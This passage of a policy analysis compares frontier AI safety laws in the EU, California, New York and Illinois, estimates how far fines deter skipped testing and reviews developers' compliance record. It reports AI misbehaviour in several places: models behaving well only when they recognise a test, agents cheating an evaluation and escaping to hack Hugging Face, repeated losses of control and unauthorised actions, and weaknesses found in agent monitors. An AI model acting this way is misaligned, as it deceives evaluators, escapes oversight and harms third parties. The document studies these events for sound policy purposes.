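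Even this comparison doesn't fully support either side. Mitchell credits the equipment rule's success to easier monitoring, credible sanctions and the use of existing systems, which made the rule cheaper for governments to apply. He adds that the equipment prevented violations rather than deterring them. Chayes and Chayes would expect lower costs to help, and Downs and colleagues would expect detention to help. All these features changed together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

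### How little eight regimes can prove

The table compares eight regimes on seven features. Even if each feature had only two values, there would be 128 combinations, and the table could show at most eight of them. Many theories will fit so few cases. For example, drug approval's success could be due to its gate, its rich companies, its well-established tests or the fees that fund its regulator.

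Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug approval works partly because regulators can identify the product, see the tests and deal with a manageable number of firms. Legislatures may be more willing to create a gate where these conditions already exist. Comparisons would then overstate the gate's effect on compliance, because the conditions themselves make compliance easier. If New York's consumer department could veto hiring software, it would still lack a list of the employers that use it.

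Comparisons within a regime avoid part of this problem by keeping the industry or the agency the same, and they are the main reason to think that gates matter. Drug companies do the trials they need for approval and neglect many of the later ones. Tanker owners fitted equipment that inspectors could check, while crews kept exceeding the limits at sea. But in both examples, the two duties differed in more ways than whether they had a gate.

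Trial reporting shows that the threat of a huge fine does not guarantee compliance, and e-cigarettes show that a legal veto does not either. These cases help disprove sweeping claims, but neither shows how much a particular change would raise compliance.

If the FDA had sent its March 2026 reminders about a random half of the trials and waited six months to send the rest, researchers could have measured how many extra results the reminders produced. Adding an explicit warning about fines to a random subset of the letters would have helped separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the reminder.

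## What the law requires of frontier AI developers, and where it is likely to go unmet

An AI company's legal duties before releasing a model depend on which law applies. The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish their own rules for evaluating models and follow them. The US federal government asked developers in 2026 to submit models for testing before release, but no federal law required it.

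### The European duty to evaluate

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is harmless despite its size, but the Commission decides, and can also designate a model below the threshold. Developers therefore have less room to decide for themselves whether the rules apply to them than employers do under New York City's hiring law, although the Commission still depends largely on developers to report how much computing they used.

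Article 55 of the Act requires the developer to evaluate such a model using state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (red-teaming). The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The article doesn't specify any tests or set a passing score, so two developers could satisfy it with very different evaluations.

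The voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply, while those that don't have to show it some other way. Each signatory writes a safety framework, a set of rules for assessing and responding to severe risks from its models. It also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the time the model goes on the market. It publishes only summaries of these documents, and only where publication would help to assess or reduce the risks.

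The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, a change that *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (Euronews, 2026) described as making Brussels the world's top AI regulator. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release, restrict access to it and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also fine a company for refusing a request for information. But a developer can release a new model in Europe without prior approval unless the Commission intervenes, whereas a new drug needs the FDA's approval before it can be sold.

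Even so, the European duty is unusual. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only the EU had a binding rule requiring developers to evaluate their models. Almost every official evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

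The survey left out the United States and China. China requires a security assessment for public AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). That system is closely tied to censorship, so a completed Chinese assessment is weak evidence that anyone tested the model for the dangers the other laws address.

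### Three states that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Each developer determines for itself whether it meets these definitions. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) advises companies to make this assessment and keep it up to date, because the state's technology department reviews the definitions every year.

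*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, published by Public.Law, requires any frontier developer to publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer can meet this requirement without testing the model, because its report need only give a web address, a means of contact, the release date, and the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions.

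A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The developer can put all this in its system card, the report on tests and safeguards that companies already publish with a model.

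SB 53 requires evaluations only indirectly. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities and how it reviews those assessments before release. The more precise a developer's promises are, the easier they are to break. Suppose one company promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons, using 50 novices and a control group, and another promises to "consider appropriate testing". If both release a model after an afternoon of informal questions, the first has broken the law, but the second may not have.

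The company can also change its promises, and it has 30 days to publish a material change and its reasons. It could therefore relax a rule, release a model under the new version and announce the change afterwards. It may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from what it publishes, provided it explains the redactions as far as it can and keeps the full text for five years.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The section covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework, but only by *large* frontier developers. A smaller developer that publishes no report breaks the law but faces no fine under this section.

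Governor Hochul objected that New York's RAISE Act was too vague when she signed it in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments also cut both maximum fines by 90%. A first violation will cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

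The amendments added one requirement that California's law lacks. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of its models. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a filing. That is $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company that has to file.

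The filing may matter more for the public list it produces. The state's financial regulator will publish the names of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will have a partial count of the companies the law covers, which they need to calculate a compliance rate. They had no such count under New York City's hiring law. The list will still omit any company that wrongly considers itself exempt. The regulator can also write further rules, including new reporting requirements.

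Illinois followed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the state is the first to require a yearly independent audit. The audit checks whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, but the auditor doesn't have to test the model. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Large developers must file a statement starting in 2027, but they don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026; Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

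| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer evaluate? | Yes | As its own framework provides | As its own framework provides | As its own framework provides |
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | Same as California | Same as California |
| Start of main duties | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Filing in 2027; framework and audit in 2028 |
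| When the report is due | Normally by market launch | By release | By release | By release |
| Who judges coverage | Developer notifies, Commission decides | Developer first | Developer first | Developer first |
| What the public sees | Summaries, where needed | Framework and model report, with redactions | Same, plus a list of filers | Same, plus a redacted audit |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
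| Who can stop a release | Commission can restrict access | Nobody under this law | Nobody on safety grounds | Nobody on safety grounds |

Supporters of the state laws have reasons for leaving so much to the companies. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Because companies have most of the expertise, they design the safety practices and disclose their evidence, which the government checks. But California still has to decide how detailed a framework must be, and the checks will show little if the state accepts vague frameworks.

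### Federal testing by invitation

On 5 May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and Anthropic and OpenAI had patched weaknesses it had found in their systems.

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI on 2 June. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit requirement. It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government and selected partners up to 30 days' access to a model before public release. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, a classified test of hacking ability determines which models the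 framework covers, and the threshold is secret. Officials told companies that the government would not, for now, test models whose weights anyone can download.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had finished the framework in August but had not published it. Outsiders therefore don't know which models qualify or which ones officials have tested. Taking part is voluntary, so a developer that declines has not missed a legally required review.

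Declining may still be unwise. Yicai reported that in mid-June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to issue a directive to Anthropic, which took its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a security risk. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a de facto licensing regime.

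These events show that federal officials can stop a model. No state law gives anyone that power on safety grounds. A developer that fears losing months of sales has a strong reason to accept an invitation, but it can't look up what would satisfy the officials. Five Democratic senators asked the White House to publish its criteria and questioned the basis for the action against Anthropic.

Congress may eventually replace the invitation with a requirement. A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Maria Cantwell's plan for a federal testing role was still a set of principles in October (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

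### What a $1 million fine can buy

Under the decision rule, a company does a review if the review costs less than the penalties it expects for skipping it. SB 53 has no gate, so the expected penalty is just the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it.

A hypothetical developer with annual revenue of $10 billion expects a new model to bring in an extra $1 billion in its first year. Each day of delay costs it about $2.7 million if it never recovers the sales it misses that day.

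| Task | Cost | Chance of a $1 million fine that makes the task worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a summary of tests already done | $50,000 | Over 5% |
| Run another test without delaying the release | $400,000 | Over 40% |
| Run the same test and delay the release by a week | $19.6 million | No chance is high enough |

The fine can make a company publish a document, but it is far too small to make one postpone a launch, because even the smallest company that can be fined earns $1 million in under 18 hours.

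An unwelcome result could cost the developer more than the test itself. If the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a test will force it to delay the release by 30 days, the expected cost of the delay is about $4.1 million. Even if the test were free and instant, the expected cost of running it would be higher than the largest possible fine.

SB 53 has no rule for counting violations. If each day or each missing summary counts separately, the total penalty could rise quickly, as it can under the trial reporting rules. The penalties for twenty violations would be enough to match the cost of the week's delay, but only if the developer were certain to pay the maximum for each one.

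New York weakened its deterrent when it gave up its original $30 million maximum for repeat offenders. By the same arithmetic, that maximum would have made a week's delay worthwhile if the chance of the full fine exceeded about 65%. Under the European maximum, which is $300 million for this developer, the chance would need to exceed only 6.5%. Even that is far higher than the rate at which the FDA has fined anyone for missing trial results.

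The calculation shows how much testing the fine adds, but companies have other reasons to test. They may want to avoid a disaster, a lawsuit or angry customers, and their staff may care about safety. Anthropic has called for mandatory tests and for a government power to block dangerous models, according to Yicai. Companies would probably do much of their testing without SB 53. The law adds the least testing when a company is in a hurry and suspects that it won't like the results.

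### Predictions for the new laws

By the end of 2028 all four laws should have been fully in force for at least a year. The earlier regimes suggest what observers will find by then.

We predict that large developers will publish a safety framework and that, for at least 90% of their major new models, they will publish a report, such as a system card, by launch day. Clinical trial sponsors registered 88% of the trials in the registry on time, when registration was easy and the entries were public. A system card is harder to write than a registry entry, but the company has usually done the tests anyway, and anyone can see if the card is missing on launch day.

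Those reports will often leave out how hard the testers tried to bring out a dangerous ability and whether they tested the version that went on sale, which are the hardest things to check. The state laws require summaries without specifying what a good assessment contains, a gap that also weakened New York City's bias audits. Independent evaluators could test this prediction by reading a random sample of reports. If they can determine both things for most of the models, the prediction is wrong.

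Frameworks will become vaguer as companies revise them. A company that can be fined for breaking its own promises has a reason to make fewer specific ones, much as countries can choose treaties that require little of them. Counting the testable commitments in successive versions would test this prediction, which fails if most companies have at least as many at the end of 2028 as they had when their duties under state law began. Public criticism could keep the frameworks specific, because companies have to publish and explain each material change.

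Updates will escape review more often than new models do. The law sets the computing threshold as a number, but it also requires reports for a "substantially modified" model, and each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as one. An AI company can turn one large release into several modest updates, much as India's developers could split one large project into several small ones. This prediction is wrong if companies publish risk assessments about as reliably for updates that markedly improve a model's abilities as they do for new generations of models.

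Outsiders won't be able to tell whether companies have filed the reports that go only to the government. The three state laws require large developers to send officials a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, usually every three months. New York and Illinois exempt these summaries from freedom of information requests, and none of the three laws requires officials to publish a list of who has sent one. The likely result is null compliance, as with weapons reviews. A published yearly count of the summaries due and received would prove this prediction wrong without revealing any secrets.

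State attorneys general will rarely impose fines, and when they do, it will be for missing documents or false statements. A missing web page is easy to prove, whereas proving that a company's tests were inadequate would require a dispute between experts. This prediction is wrong if a state wins a penalty by the end of 2028 mainly because an assessment was technically poor.

Regulators will let a popular model stay on sale while its developer completes missing paperwork. Indian officials did the same for finished buildings, and the FDA did so for levothyroxine. Millions of people may depend on an AI model within weeks of its launch. This prediction will be wrong if the European Commission, or a state acting under its AI law, keeps a widely used model off the market until the developer completes an overdue evaluation. The federal action against Anthropic is a reason to be less confident in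 the prediction because, although officials acted under export law, they showed that they will disrupt a major product when they are alarmed enough.

Finally, smaller frontier developers will publish the required reports less reliably than large ones. Small sponsors of clinical trials reported 19% of their results on time, while the largest reported 67%, even though both faced the same fines. Under the state AI laws, the main fines don't apply to smaller developers. The prediction is wrong if smaller developers publish as regularly as large ones, though there may be too few of them to calculate a meaningful rate.

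### Few companies, all of them watched

Only a few companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations, whereas New York City has far more employers than its regulator can visit and the American trial registry holds hundreds of thousands of entries. Using outside estimates of computing power, Schwab and colleagues found no developer based outside the United States and China that had reached California's threshold. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both fell short.

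A regulator can therefore learn the names of nearly all the companies it needs to watch, and journalists and rivals will read every system card. That is good reason to expect more reports than the earlier regimes would suggest, but less reason to expect good ones, because readers can't tell from a report which tests the company left out.

A high publication rate would also be hard to credit to the law. The New York legislature noted in its findings that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, although not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. A law that mostly requires what companies already do will appear to work, a problem like the one Downs and colleagues describe. The better test is whether companies begin to publish information they used to withhold.

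Frontier developers may also escape punishment because they are few and famous. Schwab and colleagues cite the analyst Anton Leicht, who considers European enforcement against these developers politically fragile. A government that wants its country to lead in AI may hesitate to take a leading model away from its own businesses.

### Reviews that must keep up with releases

Full environmental impact statements in the United States take a median of 3.5 years. AI developers work much faster. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and by mid-June it had two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the government restricted.

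If a company releases a significant update every six weeks, a 30-day government review takes up about 70% of the interval, so testers may be finishing with one version as engineers complete the next. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said reviews should take "a few days or a few weeks". Reviews that short suit the companies but limit what testers can study. Testing whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, for example, requires time to recruit people and have them attempt the work.

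Frequent releases help regulators in one way, by giving them more chances to ask for better reports. A drug company may seek approval for a new product only every few years, while an AI company submits a new report several times a year. If officials have the staff to read these reports, they can notice a weak one in March and ask for a better one in May.

### Powerful models that nobody has released

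The reports on new models are due when a company "deploys" a model, which the New York and Illinois laws define as making it available to a third party. A company can use a model internally for months before that. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it used Mythos widely within the company during the later stages of the model's development. Anthropic also reported that an early version made its staff four times as productive on average, and a company has little reason to hold back a tool like that until a review is done.

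Internal use can be dangerous in ways that a review at launch would miss. A faulty or compromised model might insert weaknesses into a company's code or corrupt the training data for its successor. Harm can happen even during testing. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 occasions across ten evaluation runs when AI agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people.

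The laws cover internal use, but loosely. California requires a large developer to explain in its framework how it manages the risks of internal use, and to send the state summaries on any reasonable schedule it chooses. The European Code asks signatories to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information to disclose. If a company sends summaries every three months, it could finish a model, use it to help build the next one and tell the state afterwards.

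Outsiders can find problems if a company gives them access. David Rein, who works for the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic had agreed to the test, which none of the state laws would have required.

Neighbours and officials could see the construction sites of India's developers, but outsiders can't see a model running inside a data centre. Companies' record on visible releases is therefore probably a poor guide to how well they review internal ones.

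### Tests that models may recognise

AI evaluators have fewer accepted methods than drug regulators do, and some of those methods soon stop being useful. Charnock and colleagues note that the most capable models may be nearing the top scores on two benchmarks of research and software skill, after which the benchmarks would no longer measure how much newer models had improved. These benchmarks are also hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power.

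Immature evaluation methods make it easier for companies to comply on paper with a weak evaluation, because an official who wants to reject it has to say what a better one would have included, and the company's experts can disagree in good faith. Illinois may also struggle to find auditors. Latham & Watkins expects few qualified candidates at first, since financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

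A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Evaluators will see it break instructions in 2% of tests. Running 10,000 more tests of the same kind would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 10%.

Gujarat's regulator could send an engineer unannounced to catch a factory that ran its filters only for scheduled audits. An unannounced test doesn't help if an AI model can tell from the task that no real user would ask for it, so evaluators have to make their tests resemble ordinary work or examine what happens inside the model. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so this problem may grow while the laws stay the same.

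None of the state laws mentions evaluation awareness. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers disclose how their internal models score on tests for it. New York and Illinois require developers to report a model that deceives them to escape their controls if this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens during an evaluation designed to provoke such behaviour. The exception is sensible, because without it the most rigorous tests would produce the most incident reports. But developers then have to decide whether deception found in testing would happen in real use, and they have less evidence for that decision the more often a model recognises tests.

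## How AI developers have complied so far

California's law has been in force for less than a year and the predictions run to the end of 2028, so any judgment now is early. But AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, and their record on those promises shows what they do when nobody can fine them. It is also a baseline for judging the new laws.

### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed eight voluntary commitments on AI at the White House's request. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately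 scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

The companies averaged 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. They did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to copy a model, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but 17% fits its scores for individual companies.) The second-lowest average was 34%, for inviting outsiders to report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every risk named in the commitment. But all 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to market them.

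A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, so some may have scored zero for work they did but did not publish. Some high scores are also misleading. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them made no models of that kind, and many of those received the points anyway. The average among the eight that did make such models was 84%.

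### Promises that change without notice

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve developers published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents against 65 criteria, based mainly on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best framework, Anthropic's, scored 34%. The criteria are demanding for a young industry, but loose wording also contributed to the low scores. Many developers wrote only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development.

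Developers also revise these documents. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the twelve frameworks and compared the commitments in 12 pairs of consecutive versions from seven developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, who has to act, what triggers the duty or how binding the duty is. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the developer's own changelog or announcement would have learned of the change.

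Developers published some account of what they changed for eight of the 12 revisions. Of the 392 material changes in those eight, the accounts left out 118 (30%) and referred to another 134 (34%) only in general terms, for instance by mentioning that a group of rules had changed without explaining how. A reader could therefore identify 36% of the changes from the accounts. The figures for each developer below come from Zhu's counts.

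| Developer | Revisions compared | Material changes | Left out of the account | Described only in general terms | Share of altered commitments that got weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 165 | 24% | 38% | 88% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 42 | 24% | 33% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 59 | 27% | 36% | 58% |
| Meta | 1 | 81 | 42% | 25% | 46% |
| Microsoft | 1 | 21 | 62% | 24% | 69% |
| Naver | 1 | 24 | 25% | 46% | 73% |
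| xAI | 4 | 88 | No account published | No account published | 65% |

The last column leaves out newly added commitments and counts a commitment as weaker if the developer removed it or moved it to another document. The table is a little unfair to Anthropic because it omits several revisions for which the company published a marked-up copy showing every edit, though Anthropic did not publish one for its largest revision.

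Across all seven developers, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, and developers were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for AI that speeds up research and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The next version dropped the example and the dates, but the announcement described the company's thresholds as "sharpened".

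Zhu and several AI models did all the coding, and the models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an account described a change fully or only in general terms. They agreed much more often about which changes an account left out, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the 34%. Zhu also cautions that a missing entry does not prove intent to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may describe only the parts of a revision they worked on.

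SB 53 requires large developers to publish their reasons for a material change, but there is no sign yet that this has made revisions easier to follow. Readers could not fully identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before 2026, and 67% in the five since. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but it may be small because a company can give its reasons for a new version without listing what it changed.

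### Missing risk tiers

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so anyone can look for violations by comparing a company's framework with what it publishes at launch. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of violations on this basis at least twice.

In February 2026, OpenAI was accused of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with a high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do (Fortune, 2026). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". A company that writes its own rules is also the first to interpret them, and unclear wording gives it more room to decide what they require.

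The second accusation depends less on interpretation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026, has risk tiers for four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI promised to assess each new model for all four and assign it a tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards it needs. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had since released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project alleges at least three violations of SB 53.

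OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. It published a system card with each model and tested GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework. It rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in that policy, so it evidently did not skip testing or publish only favorable results. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI lists loss of control among the risks the newer framework covers.

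Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers and kept them private or never assigned them. Either way, it may have violated SB 53, which also requires it to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model. OpenAI could argue that its system cards already do this under other headings. If the Midas Project is right, the maximum fine might be $3 million if each of the three models counts as one violation, or $12 million if each model's four missing tiers count separately.

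California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not seem to have acted publicly on either accusation. Still, the Midas Project could make its case from public documents, which a job applicant in New York could rarely do against an employer that used hiring software.

### A break-in that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. The testing itself caused this harm, before any release. The agents were trying to cheat on the evaluation, and they reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

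California did not require OpenAI to report the hack, which the state said fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A company generally has 15 days to report a loss of control that leads to injuries or damages, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Fortune, 2026). A break-in can be alarming without causing that kind of harm. The duty to publish a report on a model did not apply either, because it begins when the model is released and OpenAI was still testing these models internally.

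OpenAI revealed the hack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger security requirements throughout development.

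The amendment would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. But it defines serious incidents by the harm to other organisations, so a developer might not have to treat an attack on its own systems as one. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should instead have signed Wiener's earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed.

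In September Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face hack. At the end of the month he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI had admitted to Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company answered its subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages.

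*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The escapes at Anthropic and Meta lend that reply some support. The public learned the figure of 80 from a lawsuit, which shows the limits of voluntary disclosure.

The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much broader than SB 53. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state is seeking civil penalties and a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. The unfair competition law forbids unlawful practices as well as misleading ones, so the state may still be able to use breaches of SB 53 in this case. A developer that considers only the $1 million fine in SB 53 therefore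 underestimates its legal risk.

### Questions from Brussels

The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include evaluation. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative and thinks it now expects developers to have their paperwork ready. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

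By early December, the requests did not appear to have led to a fine or a restriction on any model. That is not surprising after three months, since officials normally gather evidence before they punish anyone. The AI Office has already done more than New York City's consumer department did about employers that had posted no audit, because it wrote to developers without waiting for a complaint.

Stan reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect. If ten developers each released a significant update every six weeks, they would send the office about 87 model reports a year, or between two and three for each member of the unit. A unit of that size could read every report carefully, but repeating the tests would be much harder.

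### Other developers

OpenAI appears so often in this record partly because it publishes a lot that critics can check, but other companies have had problems too. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that xAI said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. New York's employers can exempt their hiring software in much the same way, but in xAI's case outsiders could see both the limit and the score.

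According to Model Republic, users also seem to have had access to an unannounced Google model for seven days, while Google pointed to its evaluation of the previous model. The newsletter refers readers to the Midas Project's tracker for details. Much of what the public knows about possible violations may therefore come from one small nonprofit, and its choice of targets affects which companies look worst.

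Companies also responded differently to another California law, which required summaries of training data from January 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic posted theirs, while xAI sued to block the law, as Sokhansanj notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI.

The evidence on developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, is thin and mixed. Meta, which has released many such models, scored 67% on the White House commitments, well above average, but zero on protecting its unreleased weights. Its 2026 framework revision strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened and added 57 new ones, but Meta's own account of the revision left out 42% of the changes.

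Chinese developers' compliance with any of these laws is unknown. None of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments is Chinese, nor is any of the seven whose revisions Zhu compared.

### The predictions so far

| Prediction | Verdict in December 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers publish frameworks, and reports for at least 90% of major new models by launch | Supported for frameworks, untested for reports | OpenAI published system cards even for the disputed models, but nobody has counted reports across the industry |
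| Reports often omit how hard testers tried and which version they tested | Untested | Nobody has checked a random sample |
| Frameworks become vaguer | Partly supported | Most altered commitments got weaker, but developers also added many |
| Updates escape review more often than new models | Untested | The Google case is suggestive, but it is only one case |
| Outsiders can't tell whether developers file the reports that go only to government | Supported so far | No official count of reports due and received seems to be public |
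| State fines are rare, and punish missing documents or false statements | Untested | No fine under SB 53 has come to light in its first 11 months |
| Regulators leave a popular model on sale while its paperwork is overdue | Untested | No regulator has publicly found an evaluation overdue |
| Smaller frontier developers publish less reliably | Untested | The studies cover few small developers |

None of the predictions has failed yet, but most have hardly had a chance to.

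One prediction was that companies would make their frameworks vaguer, with fewer testable promises, because they could now be fined for breaking them. In the eight revisions with a published account, developers added 151 commitments and removed 31, so the total probably grew even though most of the altered ones got weaker. Nobody has counted how many of the new commitments are testable. The threat of fines also looks doubtful as the explanation, because companies were already weakening their commitments before California could fine them. They weakened 78% of altered commitments before 2026 and 72% afterwards.

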